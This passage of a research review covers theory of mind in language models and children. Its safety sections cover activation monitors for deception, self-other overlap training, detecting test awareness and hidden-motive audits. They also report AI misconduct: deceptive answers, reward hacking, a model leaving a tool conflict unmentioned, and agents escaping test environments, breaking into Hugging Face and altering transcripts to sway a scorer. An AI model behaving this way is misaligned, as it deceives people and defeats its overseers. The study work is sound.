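| garage | fridge | an honest but mistaken correction |

A monitor that only detects "garage" in the activations can't tell these cases apart. Steele and colleagues found that the value slot has the same format for beliefs and facts, so a detector trained on it would respond to both.

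The monitor should check two other places. One is the rest of the vector at the word "garage", from which a probe could classify perfectly whether a colour came from a sentence about belief or about reality. The other is the end of a question, where the router selects whether the model outputs the believed colour or the real one.

An ordinary conversation may never contain the right question, but the monitor can add it. It would make two copies of the conversation so far, ending one with "David thinks the wine is in the" and the other with "In fact the wine is in the". Chen and colleagues similarly added a sentence after the user's message. If the model completes the first with "garage" and the second with "fridge", but has just told David the wine is in the garage, the reply deserves a closer look. Reading the activations at these endings as well as the completed words would help if the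 model had learned to give misleading answers to such questions too.

This would show what the model can retrieve, but not what it used to choose its reply. Researchers could test the latter by editing the conversation so that David already knows about the move and checking whether the reply changes. The phrase "in fact" is also not clear-cut. In the texts that Steele and colleagues used, a sentence states the real colour outright, but an assistant's view on something that no text states, such as whether its own code contains a bug, might be stored differently. Their texts are also about characters such as Anna, so it remains an open question whether the same router handles the beliefs of the person the model is talking to.

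Even an accurate monitor would raise many false alarms, because most replies are harmless. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, then out of 100,000 replies it would flag nine deceptive ones and about 1,000 honest ones. It could select conversations for a slower and more expensive check, but an alarm would not prove deception. Developers would also have to be careful about training a model to avoid alarms, since the model might become more honest or might only learn to keep signs of deception out of what the monitor measures.

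### Making a model represent others as it represents itself

Developers could try to make deception harder instead of watching for it. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, a 2024 paper by Marc Carauleanu and colleagues, proposes self-other overlap, which means making a model's representations of itself and others more alike. The idea comes from neuroscience research on empathy, which links concern for others to overlap between how the brain represents oneself and other people. To deceive someone, a model has to treat what it knows and what that person is meant to believe as different things. This may be harder if its representations of itself and that person are more alike.

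The training uses pairs of prompts that differ in whom they are about. In one, the narrator plans to break into a house and look for a particular object. In the other, Bob plans the same thing. The network processes both, and training reduces the difference between the two sets of activations:

loss = (1/d) · ‖ a(self) − a(other) ‖²

Here a is the output of the attention part of a chosen layer and d is its length. The method requires no examples of honest or dishonest answers. The researchers then tested three models on a version of Hagendorff's burglar task, in which the model can protect an expensive object by pointing the burglar to the wrong room. These are the shares of deceptive answers, in per cent:

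| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 73.6 | 17.2 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 100 | 9.3 |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100 | 2.7 |

They checked for side effects with MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following. Mistral's score did not drop, and the two larger models' scores dropped a little. They also asked a simple question in which the model and Bob have different perspectives, and reported that the models could still tell the two apart after the training.

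The main objection is that a useful system needs this distinction between itself and others. If a(self) and a(other) were identical, and the later layers had no other information, the model would have to give the same answer for itself and for David. It has the information that the wine is in the fridge, so it would predict that David would look there too. The youngest children made this mistake about Maxi's chocolate. A tutor with this weakness would treat pupils as if they already knew the answer.

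In practice the overlap is only partial, because the loss applies to one layer and a small set of prompts. But the loss penalizes every difference between self and other, whether the model would use it to mislead David or to notice that he is mistaken. Reducing the first use while preserving the second therefore depends on stopping training at the right point.

The training prompts also resemble the test, with burglars, rooms and valuable objects in both. Some of the improvement may therefore be a new habit of naming the room with the valuable object. Hagendorff's harder version, in which the burglar expects a trick, could reveal such a habit, because a model that had it would again count as deceptive. Running the balanced 192-passage test before and after training would show whether the method weakens the model's ability to track false beliefs.

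### Could developers remove theory of mind altogether?

Most of the evidence suggests that developers couldn't remove theory of mind from a model without damaging its understanding of language. Experiments that disabled units or parameters important for theory of mind also impaired understanding of indirect language, memory for what is in a box, or exact copying. Small models also use much the same internal directions to represent beliefs, hypotheticals and the past. A model that can't distinguish what someone believes from what is true might therefore also struggle with hypotheticals, past events and fiction.

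The router for belief looks like the most precise target. But Steele and colleagues tested its removal only on short questions about belief and fact, so the effect on sarcasm, hints or ordinary prose is unknown.

Removing the assistant's ability to model beliefs would not be worthwhile, even if it left every other ability intact. The assistant could no longer notice that David was about to look in the wrong place, but it could still mislead him through flattery or a habit rewarded in training, since neither requires a model of his beliefs. If its weights were public, someone could also train the ability back in.

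### Filtering the training data

A developer might instead prevent a model from learning something dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues did this for biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag training documents and a classifier to choose which of those to remove. They then pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

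The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. This protection withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, for example when a search tool supplied it.

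Theory of mind would be much harder to filter out, partly because so much text involves it. The amount that gets past a filter is

text left = total × relevant share × (1 − share of relevant text that the filter catches)

The figures below are invented, for a training set of 4 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 95 per cent of what it should:

| What the filter targets | Relevant share | Relevant tokens | Tokens left |
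|---|---|---|---|
| a body of dangerous facts | 0.01% | 400 million | 20 million |
| passages that require tracking beliefs | 5% | 200 billion | 10 billion |

The same filter leaves 500 times as much text about beliefs, and each remaining passage also does more damage. If every document about a certain toxin is removed, documents about other toxins won't supply its recipe. But a model that learned from gossip how to work out who knows what could apply that skill to fraud.

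Recognising the relevant passages would be difficult too. A keyword list can include the names of toxins, but no particular word marks a story in which a man doesn't know that someone has moved his wine. The classifier would have to track beliefs, and it would throw out most novels, trial reports, letters between friends and good explanations for beginners. The finding about search tools points to a more basic problem, which is that filtering biology removed only knowledge. A false-belief story already gives the model every fact it needs, so a filter would have to remove the skill of using those facts.

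Other choices about training data look more practical. Developers could filter out manuals on manipulation, which contain specific techniques, without removing all talk about what people think. They could also keep published theory-of-mind tests out of the training data. This would make a model's test scores easier to interpret, though it wouldn't make the model safer.

Developers could also keep the risky material but confine it to one part of the network. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a method for this in July 2026, in which developers train a model to store knowledge with both harmful and harmless uses in modules that they can switch on or off. A tutoring service could then run with a module switched on that a program for converting file formats doesn't need. How well this would work for theory of mind depends on how much of the skill can be separated from the rest of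 the network. If general attention heads do most of the retrieval, a module might contain some knowledge about people while the mechanism for tracking their beliefs stays outside it.

### Did the model pass for the right reason?

Aoshima and Akiyama want safety evaluations to include theory of mind because the remedy for bad behaviour depends on its cause. Developers can train away a single false answer that a model produced by imitating its training text, but if a stable component inside the model produces deception in many contexts, correcting one case will leave the others. One of their conditions for a good test is that a model shouldn't be able to pass it by noticing salient changes or using learned associations.

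Visible answers rarely prove that a test meets this condition, so internal evidence could help. For each story about the wine, researchers could swap the activations that represent whether David saw the move, and combine the outcome with the test result:

| Test result | Internal evidence | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| passed | the swap changes the answer as predicted | the model uses what David saw |
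| passed | the swap changes nothing | a shortcut, or a swap in the wrong place |
| failed | the information is there, and steering corrects the answer | an ability that the model didn't use |
| failed | no trace of the information | probably a lack of ability, at least with this prompt |
| failed | signs that the model suspects a test | possibly deliberate failure |

An unused ability matters for safety because a better prompt or a little more training might bring it out. For example, a developer who relied on OLMo 2 7B's poor score on passages about actions would underestimate the model, because it has a working router for beliefs. Refusals can also hide an ability. Aoshima and Akiyama note that a model may decline to answer because of its safety training, and suggest asking it which interpretation seems more plausible instead of demanding a definite judgement.

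Anthropic used descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. It found them in 16 per cent of runs of a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote down this suspicion. The figure was 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1 per cent for real conversations.

These figures depend on a generous rule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any one of them indicated awareness. If a description wrongly did so with probability ε, independently each time, the share of transcripts counted by mistake would be

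1 − (1 − ε)⁵⁰

If ε is only 0.3 per cent, this comes to 14 per cent. The low rate in real conversations implies that ε is far smaller there, but descriptions of test material might be wrong more often because the material looks like a test. The measure fell when the researchers made the scenarios more realistic, which is some evidence that the measure is sound. Suspecting a test also doesn't mean behaving differently because of it.

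Evidence from inside a model can help show whether or not it meant to deceive. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which looks like concealment. Descriptions of its internal states suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, then used its own result. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers think it registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Tracing how internal features contributed to the output also showed that the early answer influenced it more than the tool's did. The sensible remedy would be to train the model to report such conflicts.

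Failing to find a hidden motive in a model is much weaker evidence than finding one. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive and gave it to automated auditors. Without access to the training data, auditors that could read descriptions of the model's activations identified the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for those with other tools. Even the more successful auditors therefore missed the motive in at least 85 per cent of attempts.

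The same caution applies to beliefs, since an intervention aimed at one way of retrieving information can miss the others. Internal evidence can give good grounds for concluding that a model has an ability, but should rarely be the reason for concluding that it lacks one. Brief further training on the task is a useful second check. If a few examples restore good performance, the model probably already had the ability, whereas long training may have taught it.

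### From short stories to long tasks

Most studies of beliefs give open models only a few sentences to read, but the systems that worry safety researchers work for hours with files, tools and other agents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Lewis Smith and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how the team moved away from complete reverse-engineering towards problems on which it can measure progress. The team acknowledges in the post that most existing techniques work poorly on large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

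*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) connects this admission to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR and Redwood Research investigated mainly by reading about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, because they expected a scorer to read them. The investigators couldn't run the main model, and Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91 pages. Nobody had looked inside the network to see how the agents were trying to influence what a reader would believe.

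Whether a mechanism found in one model exists in another depends on what counts as the same mechanism. In *Toward a theory of generalizability in LLM mechanistic interpretability research* (2025), Sean Trott distinguishes five respects in which two models' components might correspond:

- They do the same job.
- They appear at a similar point in training.
- They sit in a similar position in the network.
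- They interact with other components in a similar way.
- They correspond to similar structures in the weights.

Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from several random starting points. The heads developed similarly in every run, and earlier and faster in larger models, but their positions in the network varied more. If the components that handle beliefs behave the same way, developers can't simply apply a monitor built for one model to the same layer of another. They would have to find those components again in each model by testing what they do.

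Encouragingly, the lookback experiments gave the same pattern in a model with 405 billion parameters, though only with whole vectors. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating on tasks, and probes that detect it in real time. This suggests that internal monitoring can work outside short stories. But as the cheating versions of open models showed, a model can exploit a faulty test without representing what its grader wants, so a probe that detects cheating doesn't necessarily detect whether the model is modelling a mind.

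Researchers could combine the two kinds of study by building long tasks in which they control who knows what. For example, a coding agent could share a project with a colleague. In one version, the colleague is offline when the agent moves a configuration file, and in the other, the colleague receives a notice of the change. Two hundred steps later, the agent has to write instructions for the colleague. The two versions would differ in one early message, as the wine stories differ in whether David watches Marta.

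Researchers could then check whether the instructions take the colleague's ignorance into account, whether a probe of the agent's activations detects that ignorance more accurately than the wording alone allows, and whether swapping the relevant activations changes what the agent writes. Running the same tasks on different-sized open models from one family would show which results hold in larger models. The companies behind the leading closed models would have to run the tests themselves or give outside researchers access to activations, which the investigators of the July incident didn't have.

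## What the models suggest about how humans come to understand minds

A language model learns about people almost entirely from text. A child hears plenty of talk about what people think, want and say, but also watches faces, plays hide-and-seek and gets into arguments. Psychologists have argued for at least twenty-five years about how much the talk contributes to children's understanding of minds. Language models offer new evidence because they show how much a learner can pick up from words without most of a child's other experiences.

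### What children may learn from "she thinks that"

By about eighteen months, children understand that other people may want things that they themselves don't, but they usually don't understand false beliefs until four or five. Jill de Villiers has long argued that a particular kind of sentence helps them understand false beliefs. "Miriam said that she baked the bread" can be true even if Miriam baked nothing, whereas "Miriam relaxed after she baked the bread" can't. The clause after "said", called a sentential complement, lets a true sentence attribute a possibly false statement to somebody. A reader of the wine story has to treat David's belief in the same way.

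*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (de Villiers and de Villiers, 2025) describes a simple test of whether children understand such sentences. Children hear that a woman said she found her slipper, but it was really a mouse. When asked what the woman said she found, three-year-olds answer "mouse", while four- and five-year-olds answer "slipper". Three-year-olds don't make this mistake when they hear that Anna told a boy to play in the garden but he went to sleep instead, because "to play in the garden" makes no claim that could be false.

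Children who do well on such tests tend to do well on false beliefs. In 2007, Karen Milligan, Janet Astington and Lisa Ain Dack combined 104 studies of nearly 9,000 children under seven. De Villiers and de Villiers give these results for how much of the variation in false-belief scores each language measure accounts for, in per cent:

| Language measure | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|
| Memory for complements | 44 |
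| Syntax | 29 |
| General language | 27 |
| Semantics | 23 |
| Receptive vocabulary | 12 |

Only a few of the studies had tested complements, so the top figure is less certain than the others. Milligan and colleagues also found that early language skill predicted later false-belief scores better than the reverse. A later meta-analysis gave less support to the grammar hypothesis. Of 18 studies that compared complements with general language, ten favoured general language, though six of those ten tested children who spoke Cantonese or Korean, languages in which the verb itself can mark a belief as false.

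Correlations can't show that learning language improves theory of mind, so Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg tried training in 2003. They taught sixty preschoolers who had failed tests of both false beliefs and complements. One group practised complements, another false beliefs, and a third relative clauses, such as "the girl who is jumping". The children who practised complements also improved on theory-of-mind tasks. Those who practised relative clauses did not, so practice with complicated grammar in general wasn't enough. *The Impact of Grammar on Mentalizing* (Durrleman, Burnel and colleagues, 2019) says researchers have since reported similar gains in German and Mandarin.

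But the children who had practised false beliefs also got better at them, and their grammar didn't improve. Learning complements therefore seems to be one way to come to understand false beliefs, but not a necessary one. De Villiers herself suggested in *The Interface of Language and Theory of Mind* (2007) that language and theory of mind influence each other, since children need some idea of what other people are thinking to work out what words refer to.

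Self-control is the main competing explanation. To say where Maxi will look, a child has to resist naming the chocolate's real location. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, found a moderate link between such skills and false-belief understanding across 102 studies with 9,994 children. De Villiers and de Villiers tested 258 preschoolers, mostly from low-income families, in September and again in spring. In September, inhibitory control, vocabulary and understanding complements all contributed to false-belief scores. By spring, understanding complements made the largest direct contribution. The two explanations are still hard to separate completely, because a child who answers "slipper" also had to resist saying "mouse".

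### Growing up without a shared language

Deaf children provide a harder test. Some have signing parents and so have language from birth, but most have hearing parents who don't sign. The review *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* reports that difficulties with theory of mind occur mainly in the second group, so deafness itself is not the cause.

In Nicaragua, deaf children began to create a new sign language when a school in Managua brought them together in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared the first generation of signers with younger ones who had learned a richer version of the language from them. The older signers used fewer verbs for mental states and did worse on false-belief tasks, even though they were adults with more experience of other people. Over the two years of the study, the older signers whose language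 developed also got better at the tasks.

Some deaf Nicaraguans never joined this community and communicate with their hearing families through their own gestures, called homesign. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four adult homesigners, aged 26 to 35, along with six first-generation signers and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling.

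In one task, the experimenter took an instant picture of a toy duck on a chair, laid the picture face down and replaced the duck with a truck. Everyone who took this test, including all four homesigners, knew that the picture would show the duck.

The false-belief tasks required just as little language. Participants saw plates with one, two and four biscuits, chose the plate with four and discovered that its biscuits were ceramic fakes. They then earned money by predicting which plate a newcomer would pick. Someone who allows for the newcomer's ignorance should predict the plate with four fakes, while someone who doesn't should predict the plate with two real biscuits. In another task, a matchbox turned out to contain a key. The homesigners did not succeed on these tasks. The other two groups did better, though not everyone in them passed.

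The study included only four homesigners, so one or two unusual people could change the result. The homesigners also lacked schooling, but so did the Spanish speakers who outperformed them, so schooling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The study can't separate the effects of grammar from those of conversation, because a person with no shared language misses out on both.

Sahin found that one model used some of the same attention heads for false-belief problems and the false-photograph control. The adult homesigners, however, could reason about an outdated photograph but not about a false belief. The two findings are compatible if both problems use the same general machinery and a belief requires an extra step, such as working out what the newcomer doesn't know. People may learn that step from conversation, as models may learn it from text.

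Language may matter more for acquiring theory of mind than for using it. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man who had lost most of his grammar through brain damage but could still solve false-belief tasks. Unlike the homesigners, he had taken part in decades of ordinary conversation before the damage.

### Infants who seem to know already

If infants track false beliefs before they can talk, language can't have taught them to. Several experiments since 2005 seem to show that they do. Infants in their second year look longer when a person who didn't see an object being moved goes straight to its new place, as though surprised. In other experiments, they look in advance at the place where someone wrongly expects to find something. On this view, three-year-olds understand beliefs but fail the Maxi story because choosing and giving an answer is too demanding. In a 2016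 study by Christopher Krupenye and colleagues, great apes, which have no human language, also looked in advance at the place where someone would mistakenly search.

As with language models, a simple learned rule could explain these findings. An infant who has learned that people go to where they last saw something would look at the right place without representing a belief. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed a middle position, in which infants "register" where someone last encountered an object but can't represent how that person thinks of it. This would let infants predict where someone will look for chocolate that was moved while they were away, but not how someone will act when they mistake a rubber for a sweet.

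A bigger problem is that many laboratories have failed to reproduce the infant results. One small study of 19 children found that early looking behaviour predicted success on the ordinary task at four and a half, but older children's results on looking tests don't relate consistently to what they say. Meristo, Surian and Strid (2024), in *False belief understanding in deaf children*, found that children with cochlear implants, aged four to eight, did better than chance when they heard a false-belief story but not on two versions without words. If language only helped children understand the question, removing the words should have made the task easier. These children may have learned a way of reasoning about beliefs that depends on hearing a story.

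### What text alone can teach

Language models let researchers study what can be learned from text alone, which they cannot do with children. If a model trained only on text responds to a story as people do, the statistics of text are enough, in principle, to produce that response. A model's failure supports a weaker conclusion, because a different network, or the same one trained on more text, might have succeeded.

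Trott and colleagues used this reasoning on the 192-passage test. They first asked how well each model's log-odds predicted the answers of the 613 people, and then whether knowing what the character had seen improved the prediction. In simplified form, their equation is

log-odds that a person says "garage" = β₀ + β₁ · (model's log-odds) + β₂ · (David missed the move) + other terms

The other terms cover the final sentence's wording, the order in which the story mentions the two places, and differences between items. If the statistics of text fully accounted for people's sensitivity to what David saw, the model's log-odds would already contain that information and β₂ would be close to zero. To test this, the researchers fitted the equation with and without the β₂ term and compared the likelihoods L of the human answers:

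likelihood-ratio statistic = 2 · ( ln L(with β₂) − ln L(without β₂) )

If the term added nothing, this number would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty. It was between 123.6 and 195.4 for the 41 models, and between 117.6 and 174.5 for the seven additional, mostly larger models. Every model's log-odds left most of the effect of David's knowledge unexplained.

The researchers also tested whether a model's log-odds improve the prediction of people's answers once the equation includes what David saw. They used AIC, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises by 2 for each extra term. Adding the log-odds changed AIC by between +2, which means no improvement in fit, and about −8. That corresponds to a likelihood-ratio statistic of at most about 10, less than a tenth of what David's knowledge contributed in the other comparison. On their own, the log-odds of the best model, a version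 of OLMo 2 13B, accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in people's answers across passages.

People are also more accurate, at 82.7 per cent compared with 74.5 per cent for the best models. The gap is specific to the effect of what David saw, since the word "thinks" affects people about as much as it affects the typical model.

The result indicates that a network can become somewhat sensitive to what characters know by learning from text, which fits the idea that language helps children understand minds. It also indicates that these open models are less sensitive to what characters know than people are. People might still get the rest of their sensitivity from language, because a better learner might extract more from the same text.

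Trott and colleagues didn't test the much larger closed models, which might well close the gap. But if one did, it would be poor evidence of what models can learn from text alone, because its developer has probably also trained it on images, human ratings and rewarded tasks, and hasn't published the details. The same caution applies, less strongly, to the instruction-tuned models among the 41. A model could also pass this test without working like a person internally, since any method that made its log-odds follow David's knowledge closely enough would leave little for β₂ to explain.

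### Millions of words against billions

OLMo 2 7B did reliably better than chance on the belief test only after at least 300 billion tokens. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, that is about 225 billion words. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on childlike amounts of text, estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. By the age of five, when most children pass the standard task, that adds up to 10 to 35 million. The ratio is then

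225 billion / 35 million ≈ 6,400 for a child who hears a lot of speech

225 billion / 10 million = 22,500 for a child who hears little

This probably understates the difference, because the model was only beating chance at that point, while most five-year-olds pass. But the tests also differ, because children usually see the story acted out or in pictures, while the model has to follow a written passage.

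Much of the text a model trains on is recipes, news and code, which may have little to do with beliefs. But even if a word of family conversation were a hundred times as likely to be useful as a word from the web, the child in the talkative family would still need only about 1/64 as much useful material as the model.

Trott and colleagues list three things that might account for the difference: connecting words to the world, taking part in social life, and innate biological constraints. A child who hears "Daddy thinks it's in the car" can also see that it isn't there, watch Daddy walk outside, and see him come back annoyed, while a model gets only the sentence. The homesigners had thirty years of company but almost no shared language, and they also fell short. The simplest reading of the two cases is that words and social experience each make the other more informative, although a handful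 of homesigners and a few families of open models are limited evidence for this.

Models also allow an experiment that would be unethical with children. Researchers could remove sentences containing phrases such as "Anna says that" and "Anna thinks that" from one copy's training text, and remove the same number of sentences with "after" or "because" from another's. If only the first copy had trouble with stories about David, the result would favour de Villiers's hypothesis over the view that any rich conversation will do. The stories would have to end with an action, since otherwise the first copy might fail just because "thinks the wine is" had become unfamiliar. The result would concern a network rather than a child, but it would show whether sentences about what people say and think carry information that a learner can't easily get from other text.

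### Opposite mistakes

Young children's errors follow a clear pattern. In the early studies that led Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, to combine 178 separate studies, younger preschoolers didn't guess about false beliefs but were systematically wrong. They tend to name the place where the object really is, which gives the right answer if the belief is true. Averaging over the two final sentences gives these results for OLMo 2, in per cent correct:

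| OLMo 2 model | False beliefs | True beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 27 | 76 |
| 7B | 30 | 84 |
| 13B | 74 | 54 |
| 32B | 91 | 55 |

The two smaller models show the same pattern as three-year-olds, and the two larger ones show the reverse. But most of the larger models' difficulty with true beliefs comes from the word "thinks", and true beliefs were easier overall across all the models that Rivière and colleagues tested, so it would be wrong to say that models in general develop in the opposite direction from children.

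Slightly older children complicate the contrast further. In 2010, William Fabricius and colleagues reported that many four- and five-year-olds who pass false-belief tasks start to fail true-belief ones, then pass them again a year or two later. Nese Oktay-Gür and Hannes Rakoczy argued in 2017 that the question confuses these children. If Maxi watched the chocolate move, asking where he thinks it is seems pointless unless there is a catch. This resembles the explanation that the larger models infer too much from "thinks". But children hear this strange question from an adult who presumably has a reason for asking, while a model may have learned only that "thinks" tends to appear with mistaken beliefs.

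### The same task in a brain and in a network

Brain researchers also use the false-photograph control. *Intracranial Recordings in Epilepsy*, a 2025 review, reports that belief stories consistently produce a stronger response than photograph stories in the temporoparietal junction (above and behind the ear) and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (near the midline at the front of the brain).

Such scans average over huge numbers of neurons. Jamali and colleagues (2021) recorded single prefrontal neurons in 15 patients who answered questions about false beliefs while awake during brain surgery. According to *Single Neurons Identified That Support Social Reasoning*, a summary by Mass General, the hospital involved, the activity for other people's beliefs differed from the activity for physical representations, such as photographs, and for the patient's own beliefs. Some neurons also encoded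 details of what the other person believed. In *Spatiotemporal Profile of the Temporoparietal Junction in Theory of Mind*, Soni, Federico and colleagues (2026) recorded from electrodes in 14 epilepsy patients and also found stronger responses to theory-of-mind questions in the temporoparietal junction.

Like a successful probe, these scans and recordings show that the information is present, but not that the brain needs those cells to answer. Electrical stimulation is closer to an intervention. In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham stimulated the two regions in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The fullest account is a news report, Хартия'97's *Ученые рассказали, какие участки мозга помогают нам понимать мысли других людей* (2026). Of 25 patients, 17 provided usable data on behaviour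 and 15 on connections between brain areas.

Without stimulation, the patients took longer to answer questions about photographs than questions about beliefs. Stimulating the temporoparietal junction narrowed this gap, mainly because answers became faster, so answers about photographs must have sped up more than answers about beliefs. Stimulating the prefrontal region made no significant difference to speed or accuracy. Neither kind of stimulation changed how closely the areas of the default mode network, which contributes to social thinking and memory, worked together.

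Хартия'97 concludes that the work helps to map areas without which others' beliefs are hard to understand, but faster answers can't show that. If the temporoparietal junction were necessary for understanding beliefs in particular, disrupting it should have made answers about beliefs slower or worse. Stimulation can also excite a region instead of disrupting it, which makes the effect hard to interpret, and the sample was small. Soutschek and Mattes noted in *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior* that there was no consensus on which social behaviours this region controls, and the new result doesn't settle the question.

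Any system that can report both where David thinks the wine is and where it really is must somehow keep the two apart. Finding that separation in both a brain and a language model therefore shows only that both can do the task, not that these brain regions and neurons correspond to parts of the model, such as the router that selects between belief and fact.

There are also reasons to expect that people and models use different mechanisms. A transformer keeps a vector for every earlier word and can read any of them back, as it does in a lookback. People don't have such a record. Jacqueline Sachs showed in 1967 that listeners soon forget a sentence's exact wording but remember its meaning. AlKhamissi and colleagues also mostly failed to find counterparts to these brain regions in language models when they used the stories that locate the regions in people.

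Similarities between people and models would be more informative if the task didn't require them. Models that number the items in a long list confuse neighbouring ones, especially in the middle. Researchers could give people stories with a dozen characters and see whether people also attribute a belief to the character mentioned just before or after the right one. If they did, it would only hint at a shared mechanism, because people also swap neighbouring items when they recall a list of words, and many kinds of memory could produce the same error.
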